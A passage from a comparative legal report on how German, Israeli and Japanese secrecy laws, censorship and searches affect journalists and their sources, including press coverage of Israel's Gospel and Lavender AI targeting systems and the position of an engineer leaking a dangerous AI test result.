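Reporters got into trouble over official secrets more often than over state secrets. In 1979 parliament repealed an offence that had punished people outside government for publishing material marked secret. But prosecutors could still accuse a journalist of aiding the official who leaked the material, which gave them grounds to search a newsroom.

They used it against *Cicero*, a monthly political magazine. In April 2005 the magazine published a freelance journalist's article about a terrorist, which quoted at length from a classified report by the Federal Criminal Police Office. After failing to find the leaker, investigators searched the magazine's offices and the journalist's home and office that September, and copied an editor's hard drive. Prosecutors dropped the case against the editor-in-chief in 2006 on condition that he paid 1,000 euros.

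He complained to the Constitutional Court and won by seven votes to one, according to JURIST's *Germany high court finds magazine raid violated press freedom* (2007). The Federal Constitutional Court (2007) held that the authorities may not carry out searches or seizures against journalists solely or mainly to identify a source. It also held that publishing an official secret is not enough to justify suspecting a journalist of aiding a leak, because the document may have got out by accident or through someone who owed no duty of secrecy. An official may also have meant only to give background information, in which case the crime was complete before the article appeared.

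Under the ruling, investigators may still search a newsroom if specific facts suggest that an official meant the secret to be published and that the journalist helped. The Presserat, the German press's self-regulatory body, regretted that the judges had not settled whether a journalist can aid a leak that has already happened.

Parliament answered that question five years later. The Bundestag passed the reform in March 2012 with the votes of the governing parties, as Yliniva-Hoffmann (2012), in *Bundestag Approves Bill Strengthening Press Freedom*, reported. It made two changes:

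- Media professionals do not act unlawfully by aiding a breach of section 353b if they only receive, analyse or publish the secret.
- Investigators who suspect a journalist of taking part in an offence may seize material covered by source protection only if the suspicion is strong. The same standard applies to arrest warrants.

The exemption protects a reporter more than British or French law does, because she does not have to show that publication served the public or did no harm. But it covers only aiding, so a reporter who persuades an official to leak can still be guilty of incitement. The exemption also does not apply to sections 94 and 95.

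### Netzpolitik

Netzpolitik, a site that covers digital rights, encountered that gap in 2015. It published documents on plans by the domestic intelligence agency, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, to expand its monitoring of social networks. The documents were marked VS-Vertraulich, the second-lowest of Germany's four classification levels. The agency filed two criminal complaints, and on 13 May federal prosecutors began investigating the journalists Markus Beckedahl and Andre Meister for treason. According to the monthly Blätter, prosecutors told the two men only on 30 July, because the time limit for prosecution would otherwise have expired.

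The news led to street protests. Harald Range, the Federal Prosecutor General, had commissioned an outside expert, who concluded that the documents contained a state secret. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, ordered Range to withdraw the expert. On 4 August Range publicly called the order "an intolerable interference with the independence of the judiciary" (quoted in Marthoz 2015, *Germany Scores Against the Surveillance State*). Maas dismissed him that evening.

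Range's complaint that Maas had interfered with judicial independence was weak, because German prosecutors are not judges and the Federal Prosecutor General answers to the justice minister. Verfassungsblog's *Range vs. Maas* (2015) dismissed the complaint as nonsense and suggested in its title that Maas had interfered too little.

On 10 August, Range's acting successor closed the case. He agreed with the Justice Ministry that the documents did not contain a state secret, according to DW's *'Netzpolitik' treason probe dropped* (2015). He also found no intent, according to Fechner's *Verfahrenseinstellung gegen netzpolitik.org war überfällig* (2015).

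That was probably the right interpretation of section 93, since it is hard to see how plans to monitor social media within Germany could gravely damage the country's external security. But the expert had reached the opposite conclusion about the same documents days earlier. No court ruled on the question, so a future prosecutor could still adopt the expert's view.

### Does scandal make the law better?

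In Germany, two attacks on the press led to new protections. The *Spiegel* affair led to the principles of 1966 and the reform of 1968, and the *Cicero* search led to the ruling of 2007 and the reform of 2012. Reporters can cite these protections in court whoever is in government.

The Netzpolitik case is an exception to the pattern because it ended through an outcry and a minister's decision, neither of which binds anyone in the next case. A different minister could use the same authority over prosecutors to press for charges. The Greens responded to the scandal with a motion in 2016 that would have extended the press exemption to treason and incitement, and limited state secrets to information classified at the second-highest level or above, which would have ruled out the Netzpolitik investigation from the start. As of November 2021, the Criminal Code contained none of these changes.

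People are also more likely to be outraged when the journalist under investigation is well known. Few people outside Bavaria would have noticed the case of Hubert Denk, a freelance reporter in Passau who had looked into party donations. Ströbele and colleagues described how investigators, apparently trying to find his sources, accused him of inciting a leak, which the 2012 reform does not cover.

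Courts still order searches that other judges later rule unlawful. According to Particle.news' *Germany’s Top Court Strikes Down Police Raid on Radio Dreyeckland Journalist*, the Constitutional Court ruled that police had violated press and broadcasting freedom in January 2023 when they searched the home of a radio journalist who had linked to a banned website's archive. The judges held that private rooms where a journalist keeps editorial material deserve the same protection as a newsroom.

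In October 2026 a Hamburg court issued search orders against the weekly *Die Zeit* and one of its journalists to obtain interview recordings, made for a podcast, as evidence in a criminal trial. Miller-Aichholz's *Durchsuchungsbefehl gegen die Wochenzeitung Die Zeit* (2026) reported that officers threatened to search the newsroom and an editor's home unless the paper handed over the recordings. The court sought the content of the interviews more than the name of a source, so the *Cicero* rule did not clearly forbid the search. Otte (2026), in *Aus der Zeit gegriffen*, argued that it had still damaged sources' trust in the press. Two weeks later the same court found the seizure partly unlawful, according to taz's *Eingriff in die Pressefreiheit* (2026).

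Neither case involved state secrets. A dispute in Bremen the next month came closer because it arose from a search for a leak in the police. *Suche nach Leck bei der Polizei* (Bruhn, 2026) reports that the broadcaster Radio Bremen alleged lawbreaking and spying after learning that a journalist was to be questioned about his sources. Its headline said only that press freedom had "perhaps" come under attack. The European Media Freedom Act now also restricts such searches and questioning.

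### The source

None of these reforms gave journalists' sources a defence. Prosecutors closed the case against Netzpolitik's journalists but kept looking for whoever had supplied the documents, and passed that investigation to other offices (The Local, 2015). No prosecution appears to have followed.

The leading case on officials is that of Werner Pätsch, an employee of the domestic intelligence agency who revealed in 1963 that it was using Allied services to get around the constitutional protection of telephone calls. The Federal Court of Justice convicted him of breaching official secrecy and gave him a short suspended sentence, and the Constitutional Court upheld the conviction in 1970. The judges accepted in principle that an official may expose a serious breach of the constitution, but they normally expect her to try internal remedies first. An engineer whose superiors deceived parliament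 and ignored her warnings would therefore have some chance of defending a disclosure, but less if they acted lawfully and merely took a reckless risk.

The Greens' motion would have helped her in both situations. Under it, an official who revealed an official secret to prevent or end a danger to life, health or the environment would have committed no crime, provided that nobody else was likely to act in time and the public interest in disclosure considerably outweighed the interest in secrecy. The proposal covered only official secrets, so she could still have faced up to ten years in prison if a court decided her test result was a state secret.

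## What does Israel's military censor stop, and how was AI targeting reported?

Israeli journalists must submit certain stories to the military censor, an army officer, before publishing them. No other country compared here has such a rule, and Britain's DSMA notices are voluntary. In 2025 the censor banned 753 news items and cut parts of another 4,974. Despite the censorship, within six months of the start of the Gaza war in October 2023, a small magazine had described two AI systems that the army was using to choose bombing targets.

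Israel also punishes leaks severely. Under the Penal Law, prosecutors can charge sources and journalists with passing on secret information without proving that it caused damage. Sources have no public interest defence, and prosecutors need to show only that state security required secrecy or that the government had declared the subject secret.

| Section | Who can commit the offence | Conduct | Maximum penalty |
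|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | Anyone | Passing on secret information without authority | 15 years; life with intent to harm state security |
| 113 | Anyone | Obtaining or keeping secret information without authority | 7 years; 15 with the same intent |
| 117 | Current and former public servants | Passing on other official information without authority | 3 years |

A reporter accused only of obtaining or keeping a secret has a defence if she did nothing unlawful to get it and acted in good faith for a reasonable purpose. The defence does not cover passing the secret on, including by publishing it.

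### The 1945 regulations and the editors' agreement

The censor's powers come from the Defence (Emergency) Regulations, which Britain issued in 1945 while it governed Palestine. Israel kept them at independence. Regulation 87 lets the censor ban anything he thinks is likely to harm defence, public safety or public order, and regulation 97 lets him demand material before publication, as Israel's High Court explained in *Schnitzer v. Chief Military Censor* (1989). Publishing banned material is a crime.

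Editors decide which stories to submit to the censor. They work from six dense pages of topics, including the army, the intelligence agencies, arms deals and parts of foreign policy, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli military censor bans highest number of articles in over a decade*. The censor can also order an outlet to take down a story it never submitted. Outlets may not mark a cut or tell readers that one was made.

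Soon after independence, the main newspapers and the army agreed to soften these rules. Editors promised to submit security stories, and the censor promised not to use his harsher powers against them. A committee with one member each from the army, the press and the public settled disputes. The editors also received confidential briefings, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with the officials they covered.

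Newspapers outside the agreement had less protection. In 1984 the authorities closed the daily *Hadashot* for several days because it had reported, without submitting the story to the censor, that the defence minister had set up an inquiry into the deaths of two bus hijackers. Agents of the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, had killed both men after capturing them.

### Schnitzer and the test of near certainty

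*Ha-Ir*, a Tel Aviv newspaper edited by Meir Schnitzer, was also outside the agreement. In August 1988 it submitted an article that criticised the head of the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, and said he would soon be replaced. The censor rejected the first three versions, then cleared a fourth except for 32 passages. He argued that criticism of a serving head would damage the agency's relations with foreign services and its own operatives, and that news of the change would draw attention to the director and endanger him.

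When the judges ruled, the two sides still disagreed about 18 passages, and the court allowed the newspaper to print them. Justice Aharon Barak wrote that the censor may ban a publication only if there is a near certainty that it will cause substantial and grave harm to security. The censor has to prove this and may use a ban only as a last resort. Barak accepted that security comes first if it cannot coexist with free expression, but he also thought public criticism contributes to security by exposing failures.

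This was the first time the Supreme Court had overruled the censor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israeli High Court Rules Against Censor*, and the Israeli newspaper's challenge took six months. The legal test is stricter than the one a British judge applies to a temporary injunction. But an Israeli editor benefits from it only if she is willing to sue, whereas the British government must go to court itself to block a story. If the engineer's story said only that officials had hidden a test, the censor might struggle to show near certain harm. He would have a better case for cutting a description of how the system failed.

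### How much does the censor stop?

Israel's military censor is exempt from the country's freedom of information law but voluntarily releases some totals. +972 Magazine, which is run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, requests these totals with the Movement for Freedom of Information and has figures going back to 2011. The figures below come from the magazine's annual reports, including its *Freedom of the press* page for 2020 and *Breaking new records, Israel sees unprecedented spike in media censorship* (2025) for 2024. The latest figures are in Université populaire de Toulouse's *15 articles par jour* (2026), a French translation of an article by the magazine's director, Haggai Matar.

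| Year | Items submitted | Banned | Partly redacted | Share banned or redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Not given | 597 | 3,122 | Not given |
| 2020 | Not given | 116 | 1,403 | Not given |
| 2023 | 10,527 | 613 | 2,703 | 31% |
| 2024 | 20,770 | 1,635 | 6,265 | 38% |
| 2025 | 17,176 | 753 | 4,974 | 33% |

War probably explains most of the increase. The earlier peak came in 2014, also a year of war in Gaza, and 2020 was the quietest year in a decade. The censor has become stricter as well as busier, intervening in a larger share of submissions in 2024 than in 2023.

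In the totals, one deleted place name counts the same as ten deleted paragraphs. The censor refuses to give his reasons, to break the figures down by outlet, or to say how often he orders changes after publication. He no longer releases figures for books. In 2017 he cut or edited 53 of the 83 books submitted to him, according to Proto Thema's *IDF military censor banned nearly 300 articles last year* (2018). He also reviews files that the State Archives want to put online, and some that were once open to the public have disappeared.

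The totals also exclude stories that editors never submitted. In 2023 the censor's staff found 3,415 published items that they thought should have been submitted first, and 414 that broke their orders. Nobody can count the stories that reporters dropped because they expected a ban.

Outsiders find it hardest to judge whether the bans protect security or reputations. The censor is not allowed to cut a story merely because it makes the state look bad, but Matar told the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) that the censor does this. CPJ's *Under the radar Israel steps up censorship and suppression of independent reporting* (2025) notes that rare leaks about censored stories have involved the Netanyahu family's finances as well as military operations. The censor reportedly removed articles about a home that the prime minister's son had bought abroad. Other cuts are easier to defend. The Columbia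 Journalism Review describes an August 2025 article that said the prime minister's office at military headquarters was unusable but did not say what had damaged it. Israel had recently been at war with Iran, and an enemy would want to know where its missiles had landed.

### Who gets punished for breaking the rules?

The censor can seek fines, closures and criminal charges, but the authorities have seldom used these powers. In May 2025 +972 Magazine said it knew of no recent enforcement. The attorney general had refused the chief censor's request to investigate journalists who allegedly gave restricted information to foreign media. According to Matar, Israeli reporters often get around a ban by publishing abroad.

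The wars with Iran brought tighter restrictions. CPJ's *Israel uses Iran war to escalate assaults on press* (2025) reports that in June 2025 two ministers announced that broadcasting from missile impact sites without written permission would be a crime. When the attorney general asked for the legal basis, they accused her of obstruction, according to the same report. During the war of March 2026, +972 Magazine (2026) reported, the censor barred reporters from publishing the exact location of missile impacts or filming the damage in a way that could reveal it. The authorities have been more lenient with Channel 14, a pro-government television station. Matar writes that it repeatedly published battle plans and was never punished, although security officials thought it had done real harm.

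### The Gospel

The army had already disclosed the first of the two AI systems. In a 2023 interview, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, described a machine that produced 100 new targets a day during the Gaza fighting of May 2021, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year. On 2 November 2023 the army announced it was using a system called Habsora, or The Gospel, to generate targets quickly.

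Outsiders did not know how the army used it. Later that month, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a joint investigation with its Hebrew sister site Local Call, drew on seven anonymous current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said The Gospel recommended buildings to bomb, including the family homes of junior members of Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza. Someone checked each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. Five sources said the target files stated how many civilians an attack on a home was likely to kill.

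The army replied that it attacks military targets, not civilians, and that Hamas uses civilians as human shields. In its announcement, it had said that The Gospel allowed precise strikes with minimal harm to non-combatants.

### Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), the second investigation, disclosed a system that the army had not announced. It drew on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI targeting. The system, also called Lavender, marked people rather than buildings. It learned the characteristics of known militants, such as their contacts and how often they changed phones, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

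The officers' main claims were about how little checking took place:

- Four of the six said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. The number rose and fell as officers moved the threshold.
- About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of the lists.
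- One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.
- Two said that for each junior militant, the army permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This estimate is rough because the check covered a small sample and the officers disagreed about who counted as a member of Hamas. One source complained that the training data included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Some officers defended the system. One argued that in wartime it was not worth an analyst's time to verify a junior target, and another trusted the statistics more than he trusted a grieving soldier.

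### What the army denied

In response to questions from *The Guardian*, the Israel Defence Forces (IDF) denied using AI to pick out militants or to predict who might be one. The newspaper published the statement as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

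Part of this dispute is about what to call the software. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) observed that the army did not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. But its denial about prediction is hard to believe, because Abraham had obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit. The officer described a system that found "dangerous people" by ranking how similar they were to known militants. He also said that humans made the final decisions, which fits the army's account of its rules but does not show how carefully officers followed them.

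*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that nobody could fully test the magazine's claims unless the army opened its systems to inspection. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers Israeli Military’s Use Digital Tools Gaza* (2024) examined four of the army's digital tools and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

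### Did the censor approve the stories?

+972 Magazine says the law compels it to submit security stories to the censor, and two of its investigations, both into secret targeting systems, plainly fell into that category. Neither the magazine nor the censor appears to have said publicly whether he reviewed them or what he changed. If he removed anything, the magazine could not have told its readers. The published versions may therefore be incomplete, and their publication does not prove that the censor tolerates criticism of military AI.

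The censor may have had little to gain from a ban, because the army had already announced The Gospel and the story of Lavender could have appeared abroad.

Few Israelis would have read either investigation in +972 or Local Call. The outlets' non-profit publisher had a budget of about $1.8 million in 2024 and just over two dozen staff, according to the Reuters Institute's *As Israeli mainstream TV ignores Gazans’ suffering, these outlets expose surveillance, brutality*. Much of the Israeli press did not pursue the subject. Matar argues that this was a choice, because the censor does not forbid reports on civilian suffering in Gaza, and that self-censorship is the most severe censorship in Israel. He is criticising his competitors, but his figures make it hard to blame the censor alone.

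### Microsoft and the phone calls

In 2025, journalists turned to the companies whose services the military used. The Associated Press reported in February that by March 2024 the military was using AI from Microsoft and OpenAI nearly 200 times as much as just before the war. In May, Microsoft said that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

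In August *The Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, in European data centres. They relied on leaked company documents and on sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Microsoft ordered a new review. In September it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and it cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry but kept its other contracts.

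This was a more concrete result than the Lavender story is known to have had. The army could dismiss an article it disliked, but Microsoft had rules against mass surveillance of civilians, and employees and investors who wanted it to enforce them. A national AI program that rents computers from a foreign company, instead of running entirely on government machines, gives outsiders another way to learn about a danger and gives the company some power to act on it.

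### Vanunu and Kamm

None of the officers who described The Gospel or Lavender appears to have been publicly identified or charged, but Israel has treated the sources it could identify very differently.

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at the nuclear centre near Dimona, where Israel secretly made material for nuclear weapons. In 1986 he gave photographs and a detailed account to *The Sunday Times* in London. Before the paper published them, a Mossad agent lured him to Rome, where others drugged him and took him to Israel by sea. After a closed trial, a court convicted him of treason and aggravated espionage and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He served all 18, including more than 11 in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004 the government barred him from leaving the country or speaking to foreigners without permission, and courts jailed him again for breaking these rules.

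Anat Kamm's case is closer to an ordinary leak. During her military service she copied about 2,000 documents from a senior general's office, and later gave many of them to Uri Blau, a reporter at the newspaper *Haaretz*. In 2008 he reported that commanders had approved killing Palestinian militants when the Supreme Court required soldiers to try to arrest them. The censor had cleared the article, but Kamm was still prosecuted. Prosecutors first accused her of intending to harm state security, which carries a life sentence, but dropped that allegation in a plea deal. She was sentenced to four and a half years in prison in 2011, and the Supreme Court later reduced her sentence by a year. Blau pleaded guilty to possessing secret information and did four months of community service.

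A source who sends a document abroad can still be prosecuted in Israel. In 2024 prosecutors charged Eli Feldstein, an aide to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, over a classified document that reached the German newspaper *Bild* after the censor had stopped an Israeli broadcaster from reporting it. They accused him of intending to harm state security, although he apparently wanted to influence Israeli opinion about hostage negotiations.

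The engineer would find it harder to stay anonymous than the Lavender officers did. They described a system in daily use during a war, so many colleagues could have told the same story, and several sources could confirm one another's accounts. Only a handful of people might know her test result. +972 described Lavender more than five months after the army began relying on it, when the deadliest weeks of the war were over. A warning about a test is most useful earlier, before deployment, when fewer people know the secret.

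She would also have to decide whether to hand over proof. The Lavender story rested mainly on what officers said in interviews, which left investigators less to trace but made the story easier for the army to deny. Vanunu's photographs and Kamm's documents were much harder to dismiss, but prosecutors could use them as evidence against the two sources.

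## How far do Japan's secrecy laws reach into private companies?

Japan's two main secrecy laws bind a private company's staff only if the company has a contract with the government. Under the first law, a source who leaks a state secret faces up to ten years in prison, has no public interest defence, and can be guilty even if the disclosure did no damage. A journalist who incited the leak faces up to five years. In May 2025 the second law extended similar rules to economic and technological information, with a maximum sentence of five years. Neither law makes publishing a state secret a crime in itself, and Japan has no military censor.

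### The Specially Designated Secrets Act

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the first law, the *Act on the Protection of Specially Designated Secrets* (Japanese Law Translation, 2013), in December 2013 despite large protests. Under the Act, the head of a ministry or agency designates unpublished information as secret if a leak would risk "severe damage" to national security. The information must concern defence, diplomacy, the prevention of spying and similar activities, or the prevention of terrorism. The defence category includes the performance of equipment still in development and how it is tested, so it could cover the engineer's test result if her program were military.

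A designation lasts up to five years, and officials can renew it up to a total of 30 years. They can extend it to 60 years with cabinet approval, and designations covering some subjects, such as weapons, codes and human sources, have no final limit.

The 2024 law copies the structure of these offences but roughly halves the penalties:

| Conduct | Maximum under the 2013 Act | Maximum under the 2024 Act |
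|---|---|---|
| Leaking a secret that one handles at work | 10 years | 5 years |
| Leaking a secret received for a limited purpose, such as a closed parliamentary inquiry | 5 years | 3 years |
| Leaking through carelessness a secret that one handles at work | 2 years | 1 year |
| Obtaining a secret by theft, deception, hacking or similar means, to benefit a foreign country, make an illicit gain or cause harm | 10 years | 5 years |
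| Conspiring with, inducing or inciting a person who handles a secret to leak it | 5 years | 3 years |

In cases involving older secrecy offences, the Supreme Court has held that judges must decide for themselves whether information deserved protection. But the government told the Diet in 2013 that prosecutors could prove that it did indirectly, by explaining how and why officials had designated it secret, without revealing its contents in open court. The engineer might therefore struggle to show that her superiors had designated the result secret only to hide a blunder.

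### Nishiyama and the reporter's methods

The Act treats newsgathering as lawful business, which Japanese criminal law does not punish, if the reporter's sole aim is to further the public interest and she does not break the law or use "extremely unjustifiable means". This wording follows a Supreme Court decision about Takichi Nishiyama, a reporter at the *Mainichi Shimbun* newspaper.

In 1971 the United States agreed to return Okinawa, which it had governed since the war, to Japan. The United States was publicly supposed to pay $4 million to restore farmland there, but Japan had secretly agreed to cover the cost. Nishiyama obtained copies of diplomatic telegrams about this from a secretary at the Foreign Ministry, with whom he was having an affair. He hinted at the deal in print and passed the copies to an opposition politician, who revealed them in the Diet in 1972. Police arrested both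 Nishiyama and the secretary.

The secretary received a six-month suspended sentence. A trial court acquitted Nishiyama of inciting her to leak, but an appeal court convicted him and gave him a four-month suspended sentence. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1978. It held that a reporter may press an official persistently for secrets if the purpose is genuinely to report and the methods are socially acceptable. The judges found Nishiyama's methods unacceptable because he had begun the relationship to get documents and had left the secretary in a state where she found it hard to refuse.

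The prosecution's emphasis on the affair drew public attention away from the deal. The government kept denying the deal for decades, although declassified American files confirmed it in 2000. A panel appointed by the foreign minister accepted in 2010 that there had been a secret arrangement in a broad sense.

The court's answer to another of Nishiyama's arguments may matter more for the engineer. His lawyers argued that a deal hidden from parliament did not deserve protection. The judges replied that the government had not gone so far as to violate the constitutional order, so the telegrams were still secret. A Japanese court could reason the same way about a test result that officials had kept from parliament.

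The reporter would be safer than the engineer. If the engineer sent the document unprompted, the reporter would not have incited anyone. If the reporter had asked for it, the reporter would have to rely on the newsgathering clause, and nobody knows exactly which methods a court would find "extremely unjustifiable". In 2013 Masako Mori, the minister responsible for the bill, said that conduct like Nishiyama's could be punishable under it.

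### The 2024 Act and company staff

The 2024 Act covers a lower level of secrecy that the 2013 Act left out. According to CISTEC's *重要経済安保情報の保護及び活用に関する法律の概要* (2025), a guide from a Japanese body that specialises in export controls, the 2013 Act corresponds to the levels TOP SECRET and SECRET in agreements with other countries, and the 2024 Act to CONFIDENTIAL.

Japan's *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (2024, Japanese Law Translation) covers essential public services and the supply chains of critical products, which expressly include computer programs. Officials can designate information about the weaknesses of these services and supply chains, "innovative technologies" related to them, and plans to protect them from outside interference. Officials must find a risk of damage to national security, but the damage need not be severe.

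A company comes under the Act in steps:

1. A ministry decides that the company needs a secret, or asks it to do research that is likely to produce one.
2. The ministry certifies that the company has suitable facilities and meets other criteria, and the two sign a contract.
3. The company nominates the staff who will handle the secret. The government vets them, but only with their consent.
4. The ministry tells each person and the company the result. The company may not use it for any purpose other than protecting secrets.

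The vetting covers links to spying or sabotage, criminal and disciplinary records, past mishandling of information, drugs, mental illness, alcohol and personal finances. Officials also ask for the nationalities of close relatives, including parents-in-law. When the system began, Kyodo's *Japan launches economic security clearance system amid privacy woes* reported critics' warnings that the checks could invade people's privacy. A clearance lasts ten years, compared with five under the 2013 Act. People a ministry has cleared under the 2013 Act can normally handle that ministry's economic secrets without new vetting.

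Under a research contract, a ministry can designate results as secret before the company has produced them, if the company consents. The government's standards for applying the Act, *重要経済安保情報の指定及びその解除、適性評価の実施並びに適合事業者の認定に関し、統一的な運用を図るための基準* (Cabinet Office, 2025), require that such information be certain to appear and fully identifiable in advance. "The results of next year's safety tests" would probably qualify. If the tests revealed an unexpected danger and the engineer disclosed it, she could argue that nobody had identified it in advance, but she would risk five years in prison if that argument failed.

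The same standards place few restrictions on companies without a contract. If a company voluntarily gives a ministry information that the ministry then designates, the company's own staff can keep using it without clearance and do not risk the Act's penalties for leaking it. An AI developer could therefore warn the government about a dangerous model without exposing its employees to those penalties if they spoke publicly about it. Trade secret law could still apply to them, but only if they intended to make a wrongful gain or harm the owner.

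### Can the government designate AI?

Several subjects listed in the standards could include AI, although the list does not mention it. One is research on innovative technologies in which Japan has or wants a lead. Another is information that a foreign government supplies for joint development of such technologies. Both must relate to an essential service or a critical supply chain, so an AI system that controls a power grid would fit more easily than a general chatbot.

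Chips and computing infrastructure are clearer cases. Kyodo named advanced semiconductors among the law's subjects, and Mondaq's *Establishment of a Security Clearance System in the Economic Security Sector* gives information from joint semiconductor research with foreign governments as an example. The standards also include the products that Japan lists as critical under a separate economic security law. That list has 16 entries, including cloud computing (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act?*). The industry ministry has used the cloud entry to subsidise AI computing centres.

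More sensitive AI secrets could fall under the 2013 Act, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. The cabinet revised the Act's standards in December 2025. *Japan to Add Economic Security to Scope of Designated Secrets* (Jiji Press, 2025) reported that the draft included information critical to economic security and continuing checks on the lives of people with clearance. Standards cannot add to the four subjects in the Act, so the information presumably still has to concern one of them. Military AI would qualify, as might a foreign intelligence report about an attack on a data centre.

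### How much is secret so far?

The older system is far larger. The table's figures are for the end of 2025 and come from the Cabinet Secretariat's *「特定秘密の指定及びその解除並びに適性評価の実施の状況に関する報告」の概要* (2026) and the Cabinet Office's *重要経済安保情報の指定及びその解除、適性評価の実施並びに適合事業者の認定の状況に関する報告* (2026), the government's first report on the newer law.

| At the end of 2025 | 2013 Act | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Designations in force | 854 | 19 |
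| People cleared | 150,449 | 18 |
| Company staff among them | 5,558 | 0 |

The Defence Ministry accounted for 493 of the 854 designations under the 2013 Act. One designation can cover many documents, and officials held more than 800,000 documents containing designated secrets.

The 2024 Act's reach into private companies is so far mostly theoretical. In the Act's first seven and a half months, officials made 20 designations and lifted one. Jiji Press' *Japan Clears 18 Officials to Handle Economic Security Info* (2026) reports that their subjects included quantum technology information from a foreign government and encryption for navigation satellites. None of the published descriptions mentions AI. Ministries had put forward 217 people for vetting, all of them officials, and had certified no companies. Experts who reviewed the report asked the government to examine why no company had been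 certified, and suggested looking at the cost to businesses and at whether ministries wanted to share anything.

### Kaye's criticism and the record since

David Kaye, then the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression, visited Japan in 2016 and reported in 2017. He found that the 2013 Act's four subjects contained overly broad subcategories, and that the Act exposed journalists and their sources to severe penalties. He wanted stronger independent oversight and an exception for people who disclose information of public interest without harming national security. The government replied that he had relied on inaccurate information, that detailed criteria prevented arbitrary designations, and that the newsgathering clause protected reporters. In 2019 Kaye found that Japan had not carried out most of his recommendations.

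The government's assurance about reporters has held so far, since prosecutors do not appear to have charged any journalist under the Act. Nor do they appear to have convicted any source. In the best-known case, the Defence Ministry dismissed a naval captain in 2022 for passing secrets to a retired admiral, but prosecutors did not charge him. In 2024 the ministry disciplined more than 200 people over several scandals that included letting uncleared sailors handle secrets. But this restraint gives the engineer little protection, because none of these people had tried to warn the public and the Act still has no exception like the one Kaye proposed.

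Each house of the Diet has an eight-member oversight board that meets in private, examines how ministries use their powers and can recommend changes. Ministries can ignore the recommendations, and they can withhold a secret from the Diet if they judge that sharing it would risk severe damage to national security. A minister who had hidden the test result could therefore keep it from the board as well. A member who leaks a secret risks five years in prison. The constitution protects what members say inside the Diet, including disclosures like that of the Okinawa telegrams, but colleagues could still discipline the member.

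Officials and contractors can report improper designations to special contact points in the ministries and the Cabinet Office. No one made a report under either Act in 2025. Ministries may have designated everything properly, but with more than 150,000 people cleared, it may also be that few know about the contact points or trust them.

### The revised Whistleblower Protection Act

Japan's general whistleblower law became stronger on 1 December 2026, when a revision passed in June 2025 took effect. A manager who dismisses or disciplines someone for protected whistleblowing can now go to prison for up to six months, and the company can be fined up to 30 million yen. If the dismissal or discipline comes within a year of the report, courts presume it was retaliation. The revision also protects freelancers and forbids employers from trying to identify a whistleblower without good reason.

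The law would help the engineer only in limited circumstances. It covers reports about breaches of certain statutes that carry penalties, and Japan's main AI law, passed in 2025, carries no penalties. A dangerous test result might not involve a breach of any listed statute. The law protects whistleblowers against dismissal, mistreatment and claims for damages, but it offers no express defence to a charge of leaking a designated secret.

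She would have a better argument if the secret itself revealed a crime. The standards forbid ministries from designating breaches of the law by public bodies, or designating anything to conceal them, so a court might find that such information was never validly secret. Under the standards, officials should also record in advance if a designation should end once publication becomes necessary to protect lives. Such a condition would fit her case well, but the ministry decides whether to include one and whether events have met it. In 2025 ministries attached conditions for ending secrecy to only four designations under the 2024 Act, all concerning encryption equipment.

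### The planned anti-espionage law

Japan has no general espionage statute. The governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed one in 1985, with a maximum penalty of death, but dropped it after strong opposition. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has revived the idea as part of a wider intelligence reform. *Japan is launching its first centralized intelligence agency since WWII. Here's why* (Yeung and Asada, July 2026) describes another part of the reform.

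The government presented its first concrete plan to an expert panel on 26 October, according to News On Japan's *Japan Plans New Laws to Strengthen Intelligence Capabilities*. The plan, which concerns influence more than secrets, would require people who collect information or try to sway opinion for a foreign government to register, and would penalise those who don't. *Japan Mulling Registration System for Foreign Agents* (2026) reports that officials are considering applying the requirement to staff of consultancies, think tanks and advertising agencies who contact public servants. The government hopes to submit a bill as early as spring 2027. As described so far, the plan would not create a new offence of leaking to the press.

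A rival proposal from Sanseito, a nationalist party, would affect sources directly. Its outline bill, *特定秘密の保護に関する法律及び重要経済安保情報の保護及び活用に関する法律の一部を改正する法律案要綱*, would set a minimum of one year in prison (the general maximum for a fixed term in Japan is 20 years) for people who handle specially designated secrets and pass them to a foreign government under certain conditions. A leaker would meet those conditions if she knew the disclosure might harm Japan's security, even if she did not intend to help the foreign state. An engineer who took her test result to a foreign AI safety agency could therefore be covered, but one who gave it to a Japanese newspaper would still face the existing maximum of ten years.

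## Can British and Australian journalists keep their sources hidden?

Neither British nor Australian journalists can promise that their sources will stay hidden from investigators enforcing secrecy laws. In both countries, police who want phone records to identify a journalist's source normally need approval from outside the force. But nobody tells the journalist about the request, so she cannot oppose it, and the approval rule covers only some of the ways investigators trace leaks.

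### What call records reveal

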